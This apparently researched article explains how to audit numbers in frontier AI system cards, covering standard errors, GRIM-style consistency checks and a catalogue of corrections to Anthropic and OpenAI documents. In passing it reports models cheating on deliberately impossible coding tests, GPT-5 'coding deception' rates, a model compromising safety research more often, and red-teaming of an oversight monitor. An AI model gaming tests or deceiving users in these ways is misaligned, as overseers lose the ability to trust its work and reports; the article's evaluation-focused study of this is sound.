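# Auditing Frontier AI System Cards: Consistency and Reproducibility of Reported Numbers

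## What is a system card, and what does checking one mean?

A system card is the document in which an AI laboratory reports the capability and safety tests of a model it is releasing. Most of it is test results, such as scores on programming and mathematics problems, how often the model refuses dangerous requests, and experts' ratings of how much the model would help someone build a biological weapon. The laboratory also states its conclusions about risk and the safeguards it has chosen. Laboratories use "model card" and "model report" interchangeably with "system card". For example, in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "model card" to "system card" on one page, but in another correction four days later it wrote of "the Opus 4.5 model card".

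Laboratories write system cards about their own products, mostly from tests they ran themselves. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) write in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that publication gives the public some evidence for a laboratory's safety claims and lets outsiders examine the methods. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST, asking for comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

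### From two pages to three hundred

The idea comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written for a 2019 conference by a group based mostly at Google. The researchers proposed that every released model carry a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They worried about models that fail some groups of people more than others, as commercial face recognition had failed darker-skinned women. Their two sample cards described a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. They wanted the cards to serve engineers, companies choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions.

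Model cards became common enough that *What's documented in AI?* (2024) could analyse 32,000 of them. At the largest laboratories, some cards grew to book length. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new cards at great length, contrasted Anthropic's "150 page book" of November 2025 with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro. In June 2026, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he skipped through a 319-page card. OpenAI's cards are much shorter, and in *GPT 5.5* he called one of them stingy.

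*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathers 22 model and system cards totalling roughly 476,000 words, and puts the average system card at about 30,700 words. Dividing 476,000 by 22, which is the simplest kind of check, gives about 21,600, so the reported average must leave out some of the 22 documents. Presumably it covers those titled "system card" and omits the shorter model cards.

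### A card from September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, whose safeguards block less in biology and computer security. The card is about 210 pages long.

| Part of the card | Length | An example of the contents |
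|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk tests | 31 pages | Scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable |
| Cyber | 14 pages | Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 pages | Responses to harmful requests, and to harmless ones on sensitive topics |
| Agentic safety | 13 pages | Resistance to attackers' instructions hidden in material the model reads |
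| Alignment | 49 pages | An automated audit of the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated situations |
| Model welfare | 28 pages | The emotional tone of training transcripts, averaging 4.37 on a 7-point scale |
| Capabilities | 39 pages | 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks |

Anthropic ran most of these tests in-house. Outside groups ran some, and a few companies measured the model on their own benchmarks. For rival models, Anthropic generally copied figures from the rivals' published results or from public leaderboards, so a mistake in one laboratory's card can be repeated in another's comparison table.

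Anthropic publishes a system card with each release. It also periodically publishes a risk report, in which it argues how much danger all its models pose together. In each new card, the company states whether the new model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report.

A card comes out with its model, so it has to be finished by the launch date. Reed and colleagues note that laboratories sometimes test under significant time constraints, and releases in 2026 were frequent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in the week before Campsie and colleagues wrote, and Anthropic released three more models, each with a card, before the end of October. Corrections tend to follow quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and the next day removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable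 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June, had a list of corrections by 11 June.

Several kinds of readers act on the numbers. Customers weigh score against price. On a coding benchmark from the software company Cursor, Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored 68.0% at $3.53 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 67.2% at $5.69. Forecasters use the same tables to extrapolate benchmark trends. Regulators have an interest because California and the European Union now place duties on the makers of the most capable models, and Anthropic ties its testing to a framework for complying with both sets of rules.

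The laboratory itself may be the most consequential reader of its system card. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), a set of plain-language summaries of its cards, shows how the company uses results to make a decision. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 did not cross its higher threshold for automating AI research. On an index that combines many tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus scored 169.12. Because Sonnet was no more capable than Opus, Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Sonnet without a separate argument. If either index value were wrong, that conclusion would lose part of its support.

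### The parts of a test

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a defined scoring method. A benchmark is an evaluation made of a fixed set of items, so that different models can take the same test. An item is one question or task, and a run is one pass of a model through the whole benchmark. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next, and laboratories often average several runs to account for this. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an Anthropic engineering guide, uses "task" for an item and "trial" for one attempt at it. "Five trials" in an Anthropic card therefore means that the model attempted every item five times.

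The grader scores each answer. It can be a program that runs the model's code, a second language model with a marking scheme, or a person. The grader's rules can affect the score more than the choice of model does. On a virology test that Reed and colleagues describe, OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one right answer from a list. When the test's makers required them to identify every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, though the question sets also differed slightly.

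The harness is the software around the model during a test, which supplies its tools and prompts and sets its token budget and retries. A score depends on both the model and the harness. In the Terminal-Bench results, Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex, so the results compare combinations of model and harness rather than the models alone.

### Four questions about one score

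Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model, Heron, scored 72.0% on a benchmark of 500 questions about troubleshooting chemistry experiments. Heron took the test once and got 360 questions right.

A system card is internally consistent if it agrees with itself and with the publisher's other documents, such as a risk report that quotes one of its scores. A reader needs only the card to check whether it agrees with itself. If the summary gives Heron 74% and the results table gives 72.0%, either one of the numbers is wrong or they refer to different versions of the test and the laboratory didn't say so.

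Checking reproducibility means checking whether the number follows from the data. An outsider needs the item-level results for this, a file with the mark for each of the 500 items. If ten items crashed before Heron could answer, the laboratory could defensibly count them as failures or drop them. Counting them as failures gives a score of 360 out of 500, or 72.0%, while dropping them gives 360 out of 490, or 73.5%. Only one of these scores matches the published number.

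Replication means running the test again, which requires the model, the items, a comparable harness and enough money. Suppose an independent group does this and Heron gets 347 items right, or 69.4%. Whether that agrees with the reported score depends on how much scores vary by chance. Anthropic makes such comparisons in its September card. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 scored 52.3% and Fable 5 scored 42.0% in Anthropic's own tests, compared with 51.8% and 44.5% on the public leaderboard. Anthropic judged the differences to be within the noise.

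Heron's 72% could pass all of these checks and still mean little. Perhaps most of the items test textbook recall and few require troubleshooting, or the answers were in the training data. Either would be a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers claim. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, distinguishes this from external validity, which is whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones.

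From here on, checking a system card means testing its numbers for internal consistency, reproducibility and replication. Validity is a separate subject with its own methods. It comes after checking, because an argument about what 72% means is wasted if the figure should have been 62%.

### How far a score can move by chance

An evaluation is an experiment, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for such tests, puts it, and the score is a noisy estimate. Heron's 500 items are a sample of all the troubleshooting questions that someone could have written, and another 500 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For items that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

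SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of independent items. For Heron, 0.72 × 0.28 is 0.2016. Dividing by 500 gives 0.000403, and the square root of that is 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

Many safety tests are far smaller. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons. With so few questions, a similar score has an error nearly four times as large.

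| | 33 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 24 right, 72.7% | 360 right, 72.0% |
| Value of one item | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Standard error | 7.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 95% interval | 57.5% to 87.9% | 68.1% to 75.9% |
| Gap between two models that would exceed chance | about 21 points | about 6 points |

The last row is 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors. This is somewhat cautious. When both models answer the same items, an analyst with item-level results can compare them question by question, which cancels some of the noise because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Even so, Miller calculates under plausible assumptions that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference reliably. *evalci* re-analysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically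 significant. The standard error formula also fails for scores at or near 0% or 100%. For a model that gets 33 out of 33, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty.

The independent group's 69.4% for Heron is 2.6 points below the laboratory's figure. The difference between two runs of 500 items has a standard error of at most 2.9 points, so the rerun is consistent with the laboratory's result. The standard error could be smaller because both runs used the same items, so only the model's own randomness makes their scores differ by chance. If Heron nearly always solves or nearly always fails any given item, the standard error is much smaller, and chance becomes a less likely explanation for a loss of 13 items. We can't tell from the two totals alone whether this is the case.

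Running a 33-item test five times gives a less precise estimate than running 165 different items once, because averaging reduces the model's randomness but not the luck of which items went into the benchmark. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly, going from one attempt per item to four halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Related items also add less information than independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

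The right width for an error bar depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the exact items in a benchmark from accuracy on the larger set of similar questions, which has a wider interval. Anthropic's September card seems to report both kinds of interval within a paragraph or two of each other. For the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, it gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The formula yields 1.6 and 1.9 if n is the total number of attempts (990 for Fable 5.1, 660 for Mythos 5.1), and about 6 if n is the number of tasks. For the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, with 700 attempts by Fable 5.1, the card gives 3.5 to 4.5 points and explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. Neither passage includes a formula. The narrow range seems to describe how much the score would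 vary if the model attempted the same tasks again, and the wide range how much it would vary on other tasks like them. A reader who treats the two as the same kind of error bar will trust the Terminal-Bench 4.0 score too much.

Sampling noise cannot explain why two pages of a card give different scores for the same runs. The standard error applies to reruns and to comparisons between models, so any difference beyond rounding is an error. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's score on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. The change is far too small to matter when comparing models, but it corrected an error, not noise.

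## What errors have been found in published system cards?

The MMMU-Pro correction changed one score by a tenth of a point. Other errors have been much larger, and a few concerned the level of risk. Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic, which prints a changelog, a dated list of corrections, at the front of each card it revises. These cases don't show that Anthropic is more careless than other laboratories.

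### Charts with the wrong labels

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview mislabeled a chart on page 97 showing how models handle false premises, meaning questions that assume something untrue. The caption read "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview had the highest score, so the chart appeared to show that it was dishonest 80.0% of the time. A hallucination chart on page 99 had the same error, which made Mythos Preview appear to invent things far more often than any other model.

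The captions were almost certainly reversed and the data correct. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, gives the 80.0% as an honesty rate, higher than the 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The chart's title also supports this reading, as does the rest of the card, where Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by nearly every measure it had.

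An outside reader noticed the problem with the first chart, then uploaded the card to Opus 4.6 and asked it to find any problems in the plots. The model flagged that chart first and also caught the other one. Anthropic already sold Opus 4.6 and could have run the same check before publication. Its changelog of 8 April mentions neither caption, though jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview* dates another round of corrections to 14 April.

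Wrong model names are a milder version of the same problem. The quotation that Anthropic removed from the Mythos Preview card had come from Opus 4.6. In three sections of the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had mislabeled figures showing Fable's results as "Mythos". Fable's safeguards pass some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a reader who mixes up the names may credit Fable with scores that only Mythos can reach. These figures covered coding and office automation, where the safeguards probably trigger rarely, so the mislabeling did little harm.

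### The GPT-5 launch charts

The best-known chart errors appeared in a launch video rather than a system card. OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025 with a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that the chart gave GPT-5 74.9%, the older o3 69.1% and GPT-4o 30.8%. The bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, so GPT-5 looked far ahead of both, although it led o3 by less than six points.

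A second chart showed how often the models deceived the user. It gave "coding deception" rates of 50% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet o3's bar was about three times as tall as GPT-5's. The bars for another deception test on the same slide (9% against 86.7%) were in proportion, so the mismatch could not be a deliberate choice of scale. OpenAI later posted revised charts on its website that gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. The o3 rate is 2.9 times that, which fits the bars in the video, so the bars were drawn from the correct value and the printed label was wrong.

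The first mistake made GPT-5 look better than it was, and the second made it look slightly more deceptive than its predecessor when it was far less deceptive. PC Gamer attributed the mistakes to sloppiness rather than intent, which seems right.

OpenAI's corrected SWE-bench chart came with a new disclaimer that the company had used 477 of the 500 tasks. Critics, including Elon Musk, asked about the other 23, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5% and GPT-5's lead was only 0.4 points. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 solved. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would have been about 71.5%, and if it had solved them all, about 76%. Opus 4.1's score falls within that range, so the missing tasks could have reversed the ranking. Regardless of the missing tasks, the standard error on 477 tasks is 2 points, so the chart could not have established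 which model was ahead. OpenAI left the original video, with the faulty charts, on YouTube.

### A cheating rate that nearly quadrupled

The largest correction to a score in an Anthropic card concerns Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic gave the models coding tasks that it had secretly made impossible, for example by planting a bug in the test. It measured how often they cheated by writing code that passed the test without solving the problem, then repeated the measurement with a prompt telling them not to cheat in this way.

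| | Original card | Corrected card |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, no prompt | 47% | 51% |
| Opus 4, told not to cheat | 5% | 19% |
| Sonnet 4, no prompt | 45% | 51% |
| Sonnet 4, told not to cheat | 10% | 7% |

In Anthropic's original card, Opus 4 responded best to the instruction, and Anthropic suggested that it might be the more steerable of the two models. The correction reversed the order of the two models. In a footnote to the revised card, Anthropic attributed the changes in the no-prompt rows to a larger sample and said the original figure for Opus 4 with the prompt was an error.

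The caption under the table still says that Opus 4 performed best with the prompt, and that the prompt cut cheating more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4. The corrected figures give reductions of 2.7-fold and 7.3-fold, so readers who rely on the caption will get the old result. The corrected figures still show that both models cheated far less than their predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, which cheated 80% of the time even when told not to.

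### "Low" and "very low"

In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, published on 9 June 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in Section 2.4, which contains the actual assessment. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from the launch period, reported "very low". Anthropic revised the summary on 11 June but left the rating at "low", then changed it to match the body on 25 June.

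Anthropic treats "low" and "very low" as separate levels of risk. In July, it repeated in the Opus 5 card that it had assessed Fable 5 as "very low". In September, after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, Anthropic announced that it now rated alignment risk "low rather than very low". Someone who had saved the first version of the June summary and compared it with September's would have found "low" in both and missed the increase.

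The Centre for AI Security and Safety, at the Norwegian research institute Simula, argues in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reported several regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. One comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in the card, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The criticism is fair for this result, because the executive summary omits it. It is weaker for self-harm, because the summary does mention regressions in how the model responds to users talking about suicide. Neither case involves a wrong number. A check for internal consistency can catch a mismatch between "low" and "very low", but deciding whether a summary is too positive takes judgement.

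### Tests described wrongly

In the June card, Anthropic described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a multimodal benchmark, that it had not yet made when it ran the published tests. The scores were correct and stayed in the card, but Anthropic removed the description. The changelog entry for this fix also gives the wrong section number for BenchCAD. It lists Section 8.15.4, which covers tests of several agents working together, but the card's table of contents puts BenchCAD in 8.16.4.

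Two other corrections were to descriptions of test settings. In the same card, Anthropic had written that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "max" effort, when it had done best at "high". In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in its section on multi-agent tests. Errors like these are most harmful to people trying to replicate a result. An outsider who capped the model at a million tokens might well have got a lower score and concluded that Anthropic's score was wrong, when the mistake was in the description of the test.

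The Opus 4.5 card first said that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic had actually trained it on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The card's chart also showed scores on the public test set, so the model may have seen similar puzzles in training. On the day of release, Anthropic corrected the description and replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training.

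Some errors misdescribe how a safeguard was tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the Mythos Preview card, argues that the model's risk from misalignment is very low. The argument relies partly on a system that monitors what the model does. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitoring) had covered one key component, not the full system.

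### The corrections side by side

The table below lists the main corrections Anthropic made to documents published between May 2025 and June 2026. It leaves out fixes to spelling, formatting and broken links.

| Kind of error | Document | Correction | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Cheating when told not to: 5% to 19%, and 10% to 7% | About 100 |
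| Wrong score | Opus 4.6 | MMMU-Pro: 70.7% to 70.6% | 5 |
| Cheating missed | Opus 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam with tools: 53.1% to 53.0% | 12 |
| Cheating missed | Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp: 83.97% to 83.73%, and 86.81% to 86.57% | 29 |
| Wrong data in chart | Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-1 scores from the public set replaced | 0 |
| Wrong method | Opus 4.5 | Training had included the public test set of ARC-AGI-1 | 0 |
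| Wrong method | Opus 4.8 | Limit of 1 million tokens to no limit | 6 |
| Wrong method | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Best effort level on Vending-Bench: max to high | 2 |
| Wrong method | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | BenchCAD grading | 16 |
| Overstated test | Mythos Preview risk update | Red-teaming of the full monitoring system to one component | 3 |
| Summary against body | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Alignment risk: low to very low | 16 |
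| Misquoted promise | Opus 4.6 | "All future models" to "all future frontier models" | 5 |
| Outdated findings | Mythos Preview | Results from Eleos AI Research, an outside group, updated | 1 |
| Wrong name | Mythos Preview | Quotation removed, two model names fixed | 1 |
| Wrong name | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections | 2 |
| Wrong name | Sonnet 4.5 | First author of a cited paper | 11 |

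Four of the six corrected scores changed by less than a quarter of a point. Three of those four fell because Anthropic built a better cheating detector and found cases that the first one had missed. Anthropic handled these cases in two ways on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. For a single agent, it marked three flagged answers wrong without rerunning the questions. For a team of agents, it blocked the leaked sources and reran eleven flagged questions, and the team answered eight correctly again. Each score lost three correct answers and fell by 0.24 points, so the figures are consistent. The single agent might have answered one or two of its three questions correctly if Anthropic had rerun them too.

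Nine documents had sixteen dated rounds of corrections, counting Anthropic's fix to the Sonnet 4.5 footnote, the 14 April round and a July update to the Sonnet 5 card. Nine of the sixteen rounds came within a week of publication, probably because most people read a card in the week it comes out. Few go back once a newer model takes over, so an error that remains after the first month may never be corrected. The exception is the Claude 4 cheating rate, which was corrected after more than three months.

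Anthropic doesn't say who found most of the errors, so we can't tell from the changelogs how much of the checking outsiders do. The exceptions are the Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp changes, which it credits to its own improved detector, and the mistake in the Claude 4 card, which it says it found itself.

The errors show no clear tendency to make models look good. The 5% cheating rate and the broader claim about red-teaming favoured Anthropic. The inverted captions, the "low" in the summary and GPT-5's 50% deception rate all hurt the company that published them. However, a laboratory has more reason to look for errors that hurt it, so flattering errors may be under-represented among those found.

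### Which errors could have changed a risk judgement?

An error made while laying out a system card, such as a mislabeled chart, misleads only outside readers, because the people who decided to release the model had already seen the correct data. An error in the analysis misleads the laboratory as well.

The inverted captions and the "low" in the summary look like layout and drafting mistakes. They could have changed an outsider's view of the risk but probably not Anthropic's. GPT-5's misreported deception rate looks like a similar mistake, since the bars in the chart had the right heights.

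Anthropic made an analysis error in the cheating rate for Opus 4 and drew a conclusion about steerability from that rate. The error probably didn't affect the release decision. Anthropic chose the stricter of two safety standards for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, and cheating on code tests was not a factor in that choice. The people most likely to have acted on the 5% figure were customers choosing between the two models for unattended coding.

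The red-teaming claim is the most serious entry in the table, although it contains no number. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was safe to use partly because monitoring would catch bad behaviour. If testers attacked only one component, the others might have had weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Anthropic kept its conclusion after the correction and may have been right to, but the evidence was weaker than readers had been told. A capability index anchored to the wrong model could matter in a similar way, because Anthropic uses such an index when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

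The Opus 4.6 card misquoted a commitment that affects which models are assessed for sabotage risk. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 card originally described the commitment as covering all future models that exceed Opus 4.5. Five days later, Anthropic restored the word "frontier" but not "clearly", which leaves room to argue about whether a model only slightly better than Opus 4.5 needs a report.

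### Why error counts do not rank laboratories

Every row in the table concerns Anthropic. OpenAI appears in this history because of a launch video, and Google, Meta and xAI do not appear at all. A naive ranking based on this history would list Anthropic as the least reliable of the five companies.

The number of corrections on record is roughly a product:

corrections on record = pages × errors per page × share found × share logged

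Suppose one laboratory publishes 300 pages containing five errors. Readers find four, and the laboratory logs them all. A second laboratory publishes 20 pages containing two errors. Readers find one, and the laboratory replaces the file without logging the correction. The first laboratory now has four logged corrections and the second has none, although the second makes six times as many errors per page.

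Anthropic's system cards are book-length, much longer than the documents from OpenAI and Google. Its card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the one before it. Some models have no card. Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation*, a software vendor's list, has only a launch post for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* rated the biological and chemical testing in the Opus 4 card as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations over 16 pages. It rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It found no such testing for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so there were no results of that kind to check for errors.

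Simula's researchers faced the same difficulty. They criticised Anthropic at length for results that outsiders cannot reproduce, then noted that OpenAI and Google have the same problem and disclose less than Anthropic about how their models compare with rivals' models and about test questions leaking into training data.

Laboratories also differ in how they correct errors. Anthropic dates its changes and often gives the old wording next to the new. OpenAI fixed its GPT-5 charts on one site but left them wrong on another. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI also removed a provision from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its risk testing, in April 2025 without listing the change in the changelog. The wiki is a weak source, but any laboratory could leave a change out of its changelog. An empty record for Google, Meta and xAI could therefore mean that their cards are accurate,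 that the cards are short, that few people read them, or that errors were replaced without notice.

Counting differences between versions of a card measures its errors no better than counting changelog entries. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that stores versions of company documents, found 251 changed sentences between two copies of the Sonnet 5 card that it saved in July 2026. Nearly all the changes it describes were to spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and it reported no change to the safety findings.

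The number of corrections a company lists is an unreliable measure of the errors in a system card, even when comparing cards from the same company. The cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are both about 245 pages long and came out seven weeks apart. Anthropic's changelog for the Mythos Preview card had four entries within a day, none of which mentioned two upside-down captions. The changelog for the Opus 4.8 card has one entry. The difference may be because Anthropic had become more careful by May, or because far more people read the card for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declared too dangerous to release.

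To compare laboratories fairly, an auditor could draw the same number of reported figures, say 100, from each laboratory's latest card, apply the same tests to each figure, and report the share that fail. The auditor would also have to report how many figures could not be tested for lack of information, because otherwise the laboratory that discloses least would look best.

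## What can be checked from the text and tables alone?

An auditor can test many of the figures in a system card without any data from the laboratory. Some figures are arithmetically impossible, and others contradict figures elsewhere in the same card.

### Impossible averages

The best-known test of this kind, GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), comes from psychology. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) uses the fact that whole numbers add up to a whole number. If 28 people each give a whole-number rating from 1 to 7, the mean must be a whole number divided by 28. A reported mean of 5.19 would be impossible, because a total of 145 gives 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21.

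Brown and Heathers searched 260 recent articles in leading journals and found 71 with means they could test. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

A benchmark score is the same sort of number. If a model attempts n items k times each, and every attempt is either right or wrong, then

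score = 100 × c / (nk)

where c is the number of correct attempts. Possible scores are therefore 100/(nk) points apart. Heron, the imaginary model with 500 questions and one run, can only get scores 0.2 points apart, so 72.0% is possible and 72.1% is not. To test any score, multiply it by nk, round to the nearest whole number, divide by nk again, and see whether the printed score comes back.

Percentages printed to one decimal place are 0.1 points apart. Once nk reaches about 1,000, the possible scores are at least that close together, so every printed score passes the check. Below that, the probability that a random misprint is an impossible score is about 1 − nk/1,000. With two decimal places, the limit rises to about 10,000.

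| Test | Attempts | Gap between possible scores | Misprints caught, one decimal | Misprints caught, two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 items, one run | 33 | 3.03 points | 97% | Over 99% |
| 198 items, one run | 198 | 0.51 points | 80% | 98% |
| 500 items, one run | 500 | 0.20 points | 50% | 95% |
| 198 items, five runs | 990 | 0.10 points | 1% | 90% |
| 1,700 items, one run | 1,700 | 0.06 points | None | 83% |

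The 33-item row matches Anthropic's private test on biological weapons. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of the 33 questions, or 51.5%. One question fewer or more would give 48.5% or 54.5%, so almost any typo in the percentage would show.

The number of runs affects which benchmark scores are possible. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, so a single run could give 94.44% or 94.95% but nothing in between. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 94.55% over five runs, which is possible because 936 correct answers in 990 attempts give that percentage. The 94.5% in Anthropic's summary table is also correctly rounded, because the unrounded score is 94.545...%, although rounding the reported 94.55% again would normally give 94.6%.

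MMMU-Pro has roughly 1,700 questions. On a test of that size, 1,200 correct answers give 70.6% and 1,202 give 70.7%. Both scores are possible, so no reader could have used GRIM to find the mistake that Anthropic corrected in the Opus 4.6 card.

The table is based on the assumption that a misprint is equally likely to be any number. Many real mistakes don't fit that assumption. For example, a genuine score copied from the wrong row of the same benchmark will always pass the check.

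### When a failed test is not an error

GPT-5's reported score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't match any whole number of solved tasks. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks, and solving 357 of them gives 74.8%, while solving 358 gives 75.1%. A score of 74.9% isn't possible on the full 500 tasks either.

The rest of the table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) suggests why. Five of its seven SWE-bench Verified scores are impossible for a single run of 477 tasks, but all seven are possible if each is an average of two runs. Five of the eight GPQA Diamond scores are also impossible for a single run, and four is the smallest number of runs that fits all eight. Based on these GRIM results, the scores may be correct, but OpenAI probably averaged several runs and left that out of the post.

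Critics of published research have sometimes missed this sort of explanation. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic assumed that each participant had given one rating and concluded that some reported means were impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible. The commentary recommends conditional wording, for example that a mean is inconsistent *if* the scores are whole numbers and the sample size is correct.

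The Mythos Preview card reports the model's average score over ten trials of the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad. If graders give whole marks out of seven for each of the six problems, the maximum over ten trials is 420 marks, and Mythos Preview's 97.6% corresponds to 410. No whole number of marks out of 420 gives the 42.3% reported for Opus 4.6, because 177 marks give 42.1% and 178 give 42.4%. Over four trials, 71 marks out of 168 would give 42.3%. Anthropic gives the number of trials only for Mythos Preview, so it seems more likely that Opus 4.6 had a different number of trials than that the score is a mistake.

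GRIM can't be used where graders give partial credit on a continuous scale, as on some of Anthropic's biology tasks. When it applies, it takes seconds, and scrutiny, a package for the statistical language R, automates it for both means and percentages.

### Denominators, totals and error bars

The number of tasks behind a score is worth checking even when the score passes other checks. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, notes that developers often drop tasks that won't run reliably on their systems. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models, while Epoch uses 484 in its own evaluations. A table that lists these scores together is therefore comparing results from slightly different tests.

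OpenAI listed its 23 omitted tasks by name, so another laboratory could recompute its own score on the same 477. But it gave two different reasons for leaving them out. Under the chart, it wrote that the solutions "did not reliably pass" on its infrastructure, while in a footnote it wrote that the problems "could not run" there. The difference matters because a task that sometimes fails might still be worth counting, unlike one that never runs.

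In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes SWE-bench Multilingual as 300 problems but gives n = 297 under a chart whose endpoint matches the headline score. It doesn't explain the missing three in either place, though they could move the score by at most about a point. The SWE-bench Multimodal scores fit the stated count. Anthropic removed one task from a public set of 102, and its lowest and highest trial scores, 56.4% and 61.4%, match 57 and 62 tasks solved out of 101 but no whole number out of 102.

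Parts should add up to their total. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, of which 59.4% had serious flaws: 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, 18.8% had tests that were too wide and 5.1% had other problems. These percentages correspond to 49, 26 and 7 tasks, which add up to 82, or 59.4% of 138, matching the reported total.

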